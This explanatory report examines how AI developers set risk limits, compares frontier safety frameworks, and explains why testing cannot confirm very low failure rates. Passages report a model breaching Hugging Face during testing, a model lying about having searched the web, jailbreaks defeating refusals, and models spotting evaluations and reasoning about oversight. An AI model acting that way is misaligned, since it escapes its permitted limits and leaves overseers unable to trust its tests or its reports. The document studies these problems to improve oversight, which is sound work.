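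In December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) made a much larger attempt, with nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. The models estimate the expected annual loss in money by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The worked example above uses the same calculation, except that it combines the first two factors and counts attacks instead of damage.

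Murray and colleagues split the probability that an attack succeeds into stages, such as getting into a network and running code there. They multiply the probabilities of the stages, each conditional on success at the stage before, because an attacker has to complete them all. Modest help at each stage can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success. With five stages at 50% each, an attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If a model raises each stage to 60%, it succeeds nearly 8% of the time.

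In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers used the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they used little or no AI. Each of the four factors contributed in at least one scenario, so a safety test that measured only whether a model made attacks more likely to succeed would miss part of the effect. Those AI systems are now a year old, and the same risk models predicted significantly higher losses once AI could reliably do every task in the two test sets.

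The estimates behind these results are shaky. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated figures for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed their answers and estimated again. Their estimates differed most on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and they differed more when the AI was assumed to be more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline.

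To cover the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five experts. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that experts can find out exactly where they disagree.

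Under a numerical limit, a tenfold disagreement translates into a specific difference in the safeguards required. In the worked example, a board that wanted a tenfold safety margin would have to aim for 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and its engineers would have to block 99.75% of the assistance instead of 97.5%. Developers may not be able to show that their safeguards are that good, because it is hard to confirm very low failure rates with ordinary testing.

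*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which accompanies the cyber work, draws on practice in five safety-critical industries, including nuclear power and submarine operations. It requires estimates to account for dependencies between events. The 72% figure for the 50 models, for example, assumes that safeguards fail independently, but if the developers all used similar filters, one trick might defeat every model or none of them.

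Broader surveys give much more alarming figures and are harder to use. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced a study in which 272 specialists from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24, assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable. Neil Thompson, director of the MIT research group involved, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level as intolerable.

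In the researchers' working paper, the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, falling to 12% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Even then, no category fell below 5%. Spread evenly over five years, 12% is about 1 in 40 a year, while the loosest limit Koessler and colleagues found for an accident with 1,000 deaths was 1 in a million.

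Putting those two figures side by side in a board paper would be a mistake, though, because the survey's 12% covers every AI system in the world and includes purely financial disasters, whereas a release decision concerns the risk that one more model adds. The survey's 24 figures also shouldn't be added together, because the categories overlap. The researchers describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies. The panel also gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, which suggests that some of its members interpreted "catastrophe" broadly.

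If the experts in the survey are even roughly right about the total risk, a company that copied its limit from nuclear power might be able to release hardly anything, which would be close to zero tolerance in practice.

### Should the number decide?

Companies that refuse to name a limit on risk still have one in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, because the developer promised only to bring risk to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level. The assessment accepts the developer's point that the science is immature, but argues that the company should still state the tolerance it will inevitably operate with, as a maximum probability and severity for each kind of risk.

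Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a numerical limit on risk. Such a limit directly concerns harm to the public, whereas a limit on a model's abilities may restrict a model that is harmless. It lets a company compare cyber and biological risks in the same units and spend its safety budget where it does the most good, although they concede that risk estimates alone would allow this. A limit also makes it more likely that someone acts on those estimates, and it lets developers use any safeguard that reduces the risk, including new ones.

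The most persuasive reason for a numerical limit is that it can be set before a company has invested heavily in a model. After that, the company has a strong incentive to judge the estimated risk acceptable, whatever the estimate is. A limit fixed in advance removes that judgment, but the company then has an incentive to lower the estimate instead. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and dividing the work among them. One would estimate how much a model helps an attacker plan a biological weapon, another how much it helps with acquiring the materials, and so on through to releasing the weapon. This would make it harder for any one assessor to quietly manipulate the total to meet the limit, but somebody still has to choose the assessors and combine their estimates.

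Koessler and colleagues think the main objection to a numerical limit is that risk estimates are poor. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst events are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. Another objection is that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose technology, or should have to answer for all of them. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a reason to define which harms count, perhaps leaving out indirect ones such as job losses, but not as a reason to have no limit.

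Choosing the number also requires putting a value on human lives and deciding how cautious to be when evidence is limited. People will disagree about both, possibly forever.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that limits on risk should inform decisions but not yet determine them. They would prefer a company to work out which abilities would push the risk over its limit, then make most of its decisions by testing for those abilities. The company may also compare the estimated risk of a particular release with the limit, as one consideration among several. They would let a company keep a rule about abilities that its own risk estimates suggest is too lax, if the benefits are large or it has good reason to think the estimates are unreliable.

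That last concession weakens the limit considerably. A limit is fixed early to stop a company from reasoning its way past an inconvenient estimate, and every estimate in this field is unreliable, so the company could always use that as its reason. Koessler and colleagues also offer a firmer version, in which an estimate above the limit either goes to the board or a regulator, who could have the power to block the release, or triggers further tests by outsiders. This seems the better use of an unreliable estimate. An estimate above the limit would stop the release until someone with authority had looked at the reasons, and a release would need more than an estimate below the limit to go ahead.

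## The case for capability thresholds and case-by-case judgement

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the published frameworks of twelve companies and found none that stated both a severity of harm and the probability of that harm the company would accept. The companies rely instead on capability thresholds, and senior staff judge whether a model that reaches one has adequate safeguards.

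### Why developers test abilities

A company can count how many of a set of hacking tasks a model completes, but it has no comparable way to observe how often real criminals would succeed with the model's help. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, and reaching a score fixed in advance indicates that the model may have a dangerous ability. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts at misuse by human experts. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because real attackers may find a way past refusals.

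Estimates of risk are much less reliable, as the tenfold disagreements over cyberattacks showed. OpenAI made a related point about safety cases in September 2026, when it called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI said it was hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

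The abilities on the list also have good uses. Knowledge of pathogens may help someone find a cure, and the ability to detect software flaws can help the software's owners fix them. OpenAI describes these benefits alongside the dangers and adds that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. On this view, a company can usually keep the ability and restrict who uses it.

A company that holds back alone may also simply hand the lead to a less careful rival. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common safety standards partly so that companies taking more precautions would not lose out. OpenAI said that pausing training of its most capable models had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had done so without knowing whether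 other laboratories applied comparable standards.

The difficulty of estimating risk is a good reason to test a model's abilities, but a weaker reason to leave the risk tolerance unstated. Deciding that helping a novice make a weapon calls for safeguards, and that giving slightly less help does not, already relies on an unwritten estimate of risk. The argument about rivals gives any company acting alone a reason to accept more risk than it would like, but it doesn't favour thresholds over numbers.

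### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's 2025 framework applies two levels, High and Critical, to three abilities. An ability is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. "Severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

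| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
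| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release, and any model rated High needs strong security against theft. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of a model rated Critical, even if it never plans to release the model. It had not specified those safeguards in 2025, so under the framework, it must halt further development of such a model until it has.

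OpenAI's stopping rule is, on paper, one of the firmer ones in the industry, but OpenAI also sets the standard for ending the halt. The company expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, after finding that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

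One strength of OpenAI's biological threshold is that it compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new release can't raise the baseline. Raman and colleagues feared this upward drift. It can still occur when OpenAI decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient, because OpenAI then also considers the risk from other companies' models.

### What "sufficiently minimize" requires

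The safeguards for a High model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. To show this, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways in which a release could lead to that harm. They match each one with safeguards, choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness, and set the level it has to reach. The resulting report also assesses the residual risk.

Staff can address the risk from malicious users by arguing that the model reliably refuses harmful requests, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a model that might cause harm on its own, they might instead show that it can't carry out long tasks unaided, that it follows human values or instructions even in unfamiliar situations, that overseers would detect and block harmful actions, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage. OpenAI gives possible evidence for each claim, such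 as how long it takes to fix a newly discovered way around the model's refusals, but calls these examples illustrative.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the case. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

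OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the new version had stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the directions for preventing misuse fine but thought it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". This criticism seems right, because the framework is fairly specific about the kinds of evidence staff should collect but contains almost nothing on how good the results must be.

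The imagined company with the pathogen model refused general release because the estimated risk was above the board's limit. Under OpenAI's framework, the model would probably be rated High, and the committee would review the same safeguards. The committee could refuse or approve general release on the same evidence, and no outsider could show that either decision broke the rules.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

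In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the older framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the harm much more broadly. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The threshold for deaths is dozens of times lower than in the 2025 definition, and the threshold for financial loss is more than a hundred times lower.

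The thresholds barely moved, even though killing 60 people generally takes less skill than killing thousands. The document has three tiers, and for biology and chemistry the upper two repeat the old High and Critical levels almost word for word. OpenAI could reply that its threshold of helping a novice create a known threat already covers many smaller attacks. That is plausible for chemical weapons, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the same thresholds can fit two such different amounts of harm.

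OpenAI bases its release decisions on residual risk. Staff consider the scale and probability of the harm, the model's tier in each category of risk, the strength of the safeguards and an "appropriate" safety margin. If the residual risk is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If the risk is within acceptable levels, the company may continue development, use the model internally and release it.

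OpenAI never states an acceptable probability of harm. It says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it seems to have at least some of the estimates needed to apply a numerical limit. Without a limit, the test is close to circular, because a risk is acceptable when safeguards have sufficiently minimised it, and "sufficiently" means that the remaining risk is acceptable.

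The document is more useful on record-keeping. OpenAI commits to recording, for each model, why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning, so a reviewer can later check whether any of those changes has happened. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company also required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next between training and deployment. This gives the people exercising judgement several chances to stop a model, instead of one shortly before launch.

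### When OpenAI cannot rule out a threshold

When tests are inconclusive, someone has to decide whether to treat the model as having crossed a threshold. OpenAI says it has done so when it could not rule out that a model had crossed one, even without direct evidence. The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants to release the model with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI applied this approach to Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities, based on expert assessments and a few days of tests. After further tests, it concluded that the model did meet the threshold and announced this in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have treated Astra as less dangerous for more than three weeks.

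Unlike the Delaney Clause, this approach also does not discourage better testing. A developer that must assume the worst when unsure has a reason to build better tests, because a convincing negative result lets it avoid costly safeguards.

The approach has weaknesses. OpenAI gives it as an example of a safety margin it has used, and does not promise to use it every time. It also does not say how confident staff must be before they have "ruled out" a threshold. Ignoring a 5% chance that the model is over the threshold would be much laxer than ignoring only a 0.1% chance.

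Tests are also better at finding abilities than at showing their absence, which was the main technical complaint of Collman and colleagues. OpenAI accepts much of this and treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually get a model to do. Yet it also uses tests to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. The two practices are compatible when a model fails tasks far easier than the dangerous ones, because better tools are unlikely to close so large a gap. Closer to the threshold, a failed task provides much less reassurance, and the decision depends on the experts' judgement.

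### Five other developers

The other leading companies' frameworks differ more in their stopping rules than in their tolerances. The table uses the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, and adds OpenAI's 2025 framework for comparison. None of the companies in the table states what probability of harm it considers acceptable.

| Developer | Stated tolerance | Stopping rule | Exceptions for benefits or rivals |
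|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Defines severe harm by deaths, injuries and money | Halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them |
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Promises to keep risk below "acceptable levels" | Pauses training of more capable models if safeguards fall short; a later version dropped its commitment to pause alone | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
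| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Refers to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it; sets no criteria for misaligned models | Scored 25% or less for a commitment to halt | May consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors; balances safety with innovation |
| Meta | Lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent | Stops development if safeguards fail | Applies the rule only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm |
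| Microsoft | No tolerance that combines probability and severity | Scored 25% or less for a commitment to halt | Does not appear in Stelling and colleagues' discussion of rival clauses |
| xAI (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks; nothing for loss of control | "May" temporarily shut a system down if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | "Unjustifiable" leaves room to weigh benefits |

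Meta's rule is less strict than it looks, because the duty to stop applies only if Meta's model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If another company's model could already help someone carry out the same attack, the duty would not apply, however dangerous both models were.

Anthropic made the largest change. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed its commitment to pause even if no other company did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Stelling and colleagues contrast the extensive reasons Anthropic published for the revision with unexplained changes at other companies.

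The reasoning extends an exception in the earlier policy. Anthropic had said that if a rival developed a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add only a small amount of risk, so it might lower its requirements. A pause by one company could be similarly ineffective if everyone else continued. This is a serious argument, and a company that stopped for good would lose most of its influence over how others build AI. But a rule that allows racing whenever rivals are close stops constraining the company when it is most tempted to cut corners. The rule also overlooks Anthropic's effect on its rivals, who may be hurrying partly because of it.

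OpenAI's exception is more carefully drawn. Before OpenAI adjusts its safeguards, it must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of harmful requests and the rival's block 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be more protective than the rival. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that someone who tried once on each model would get help from at least one would rise from about 11% to about 18%. OpenAI decides whether that increase is "meaningful".

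Google DeepMind added its exception for rivals in version 3.0, which also made several thresholds vaguer. The previous version described one danger as AI research moving substantially faster than it did between 2020 and 2024, for example twice as fast. The new version compares the pace with "historical rates". Vague wording may be more honest when nobody knows where the danger begins, but it makes it harder to show that a model has crossed the threshold. Like Raman and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues worry that such comparisons let standards slip across the industry. They also cite the opposite worry from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

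### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The figures here come from the third version of the study, which revised some figures from the first.

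| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | xAI | Median of all twelve | Best existing practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 23% | 22% | 7% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 27% | 21% | 13% | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 20% | 27% | 28% | 5% | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 49% | 35% | 15% | 11% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 75% |
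| Overall score | 34% | 33% | 21% | 20% | 18% | 16% | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, so it does not reflect the company's removal of a commitment in 2026.

A defender of capability thresholds has grounds to object to the marking scheme. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, and they took their criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which starts with a numerical tolerance. They therefore marked companies down partly for not adopting a method that the companies think premature. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The scores also measure what companies wrote rather than what they did. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without publishing the evaluation results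 that its framework had promised.

The last column of the table lends some support to the developers' case. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 28% for analysing risk, the group of criteria that includes setting a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow governance methods from banks and nuclear plants, while good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

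However, immature science doesn't excuse everything in that group. No company described how it sets its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside advice on it, though neither requires new science. None gave a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users trying to bypass them. Companies already test their safeguards this way, so they could publish the result they require without estimating the probability of an attack.

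### Risks without a threshold

A framework built on thresholds does not protect against dangers that nobody listed. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria: the route to harm is plausible, the capability can be measured, and the harm would be severe, beyond what existing tools could already cause, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement criterion can exclude dangers because they are poorly understood, and these may deserve the most caution.

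The best-known omission is persuasion, which OpenAI's earlier framework had tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI answered that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and often needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would address the problem through rules on political use of its products and investigations of misuse.

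The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society has to deal with much AI persuasion, but argues that society could not cope with the most extreme level in OpenAI's first framework. Even a model one level below that would be about as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country. The commentary says a company should start tracking such a danger long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI's monitoring after release can catch an influence operation, but only after people have seen its messages.

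Manipulation returned in the 2026 document as one of four risk categories, but it still has no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and continues to prefer monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Adding a risk to the list does little by itself if the company can't say what level of ability would trigger a response.

Several dangers that might arise from a model acting on its own had a similar status in 2025. OpenAI listed undermining safeguards, deliberately underperforming in tests and carrying out long tasks without direction as subjects for research, without setting High or Critical levels for them. It still required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's list had partly covered this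 danger, but the strongest protections came too late in the process. Axios reports that after the breach OpenAI introduced safeguards earlier in development.

Dangers that nobody has thought of are harder still to handle. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 0% for looking for unknown kinds of risk before release, and the other four 10%. In its first framework, OpenAI included a team for finding new categories of risk and admitted that its list was almost certainly incomplete. Cohere defends leaving out some known risks, including models that copy themselves, by arguing that research into their likelihood is immature and often doesn't clearly explain how the harm would happen. That is a fair reason not to invent a precise threshold, but companies should still look for risks. They could pay outsiders to search for new dangers without knowing in advance what they would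 find.

Another answer is to limit general ability, which doesn't require anyone to name the danger first. Altman and Brockman's proposal would have companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They suggest basing those levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much more dangerous through better reasoning while its perplexity hardly changed, so the thresholds would have to rely mainly on the other tests. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity scores, because they come from its internal code.

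## Can a system with unknown failure modes meet a zero-tolerance standard?

Nobody can list every way a large language model might fail. Whether one can still meet a zero-tolerance standard depends on what the board wants to be zero. No amount of testing can show that the probability of failure is zero. A company can go years with zero catastrophes, but that record is weak evidence about the next year. It can also have zero breaches of its own release rules, but a model that passes them all may still be dangerous.

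### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of its uses, and testers try it on *n* independent, randomly chosen uses. The chance that every test is clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains plausible is then the solution to:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

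Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The limit falls as the number of tests rises, but it never reaches zero. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets for language models typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in public use process billions a day. The table shows how much failure is still possible in a service with a billion uses a day when testing has found none.

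| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. Most failures also hurt nobody, because a dangerous answer leads to an attack only if the person who receives it is willing and able to carry one out. A board with a numerical limit can take both points into account, but they don't help a board that accepts no probability of harm, because the product of two small probabilities is still above zero.

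### What engineers learned from flight software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers took over flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure would give them a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

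Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing needed. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on 0.08% after they removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for flight. But the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years.

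The other is redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority result. If two versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail on only 1 in a million. But programmers may make the same mistakes on the same hard inputs, and checking that they don't would require the amount of testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid. An AI developer faces the same difficulty if it combines a model's trained refusals with two filters and multiplies the three failure rates.

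Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing can justify only limited confidence in a system's reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give only about even odds that it will run that long again. By this reasoning, 10,000 clean tests give about even odds that the next 10,000 uses will be clean. A service with a billion uses a day reaches 10,000 in less than a second. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that adding evidence from good engineering practice and the system's structure raises the reliability an engineer can demonstrate, but not to the levels that the most critical systems need.

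According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software in its most demanding category, but also recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day in service, and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, they can test a very long working life's worth of inputs in about 16 months. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight computers take ten or more inputs a second.

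Chatbots are somewhere in between. Each conversation is short, and a developer can run huge numbers of them in parallel. Three billion tests would be three days' traffic for the service in the table, which is expensive but possible. So the sheer number of tests is a smaller obstacle for a chatbot than it was for an aircraft, at least while the tests are brief. (A model working as an agent may use software tools hundreds of times in one task, which makes each test much slower.)

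Developers use other AI models to grade the answers. If a grader misses half of the real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no detected failures doubles to 6/*n*. The larger problem is that the formula assumes the tests resemble real use, which is much harder to arrange for AI than for a flight computer.

### Attackers, new uses and identical copies

Random testing measures how often ordinary use goes wrong, but an attacker searches for the input that fails. If one prompt in a billion unlocks a dangerous ability, ordinary customers of the service would hit it about once a day. An attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for everyone else. Collman and colleagues compare this to computer security, where blocking 99% of the ways in can stop only 1% of attacks. They also note that protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's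 refusals) tend to fail within days or even minutes of a model's release.

Developers respond by paying people to attack the model before release, or by automating the search. This finds failures that random tests would miss, but the result is no longer a probability (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*), because the testers chose prompts that were likely to work. The board then has a failure rate from random tests, which doesn't apply to attackers, and a list of successful attacks without an estimate of how often they would occur.

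People also change what they do with a model after its release. They connect it to new tools, build products on it and ask it for things that its predecessor couldn't do. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series from week to week. The typical variation while one model was in service was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the instructions it gives the model. Whatever the cause, a test result from the month before launch can go out of date even if the model itself stays the same.

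The copies of a model are also identical, so they can all fail together. If a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of doing something harmful on a given day, and they fail independently, the company sees about one failure a day and can learn from each. Suppose instead that they all fail when they read a certain phrase, which has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on a popular website on any given day. The average number of failures is the same, but the record will almost certainly look perfect until the day a million copies fail at once. Running the same test on a million identical copies adds very little to running it on one.

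Copies of a model may also influence each other. Ziosi and colleagues report that most current assessments cover one model in isolation, and that tests of interactions between models are underdeveloped.

### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Unlike a flight computer, a language model might behave better because it is being tested. The 3/*n* limit would then apply only to its behaviour during tests.

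Williams and colleagues at OpenAI measured how easily a model can spot a test. They gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. For each type of traditional test, the copies labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

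A model that can recognise a test may not act on that knowledge, so Williams and colleagues also used a monitor to look for "metagaming", which is any reasoning by the model about how people are overseeing it. It appeared in 62–76% of samples from alignment tests (tests of whether a model pursues goals its developer doesn't want) and in 0.12% of real conversations. By the monitor's assessment, metagaming also affected the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in realistic conversations. These counts would miss any metagaming that a model doesn't write down.

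Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 100 of them provide any evidence about its behaviour in real use. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 3%, which raises the limit for the service in the table from 300,000 failures a day to 30 million. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves like this, but the developer would need evidence that it doesn't, and more tests of the same kind would not provide it.

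OpenAI's answer, which it calls deployment simulation, is to make tests out of real conversations. Researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, delete the last answer and have the new model write a replacement. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. This is a large improvement, and it suggests that much of the problem came from careless test design. The method is harder to use for agents, because researchers have to imitate every website, file and program the agent might use. Letting an untested model act on the real ones could cause the harm that they are trying to predict.

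### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Deployment simulation also gives a forecast that researchers can check after release. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures, but analysed the earlier models retrospectively.

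When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past, were correct 54% of the time on the same categories. The simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories and was no better overall. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They blame this mostly on differences between the simulated software and the real product, which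 engineers can probably fix.

Very rare failures are a more basic problem. OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure just below that rate could happen almost 5,000 times a day. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, but would happen 100 times a day in public use.

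Several research groups have tried to estimate how often rare failures will occur without waiting for them to happen. Jones and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, note that a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A prompt that gets a safe answer on one attempt may still get a dangerous one about once in 1,000 attempts. They call the probability that a prompt produces a dangerous answer its elicitation probability.

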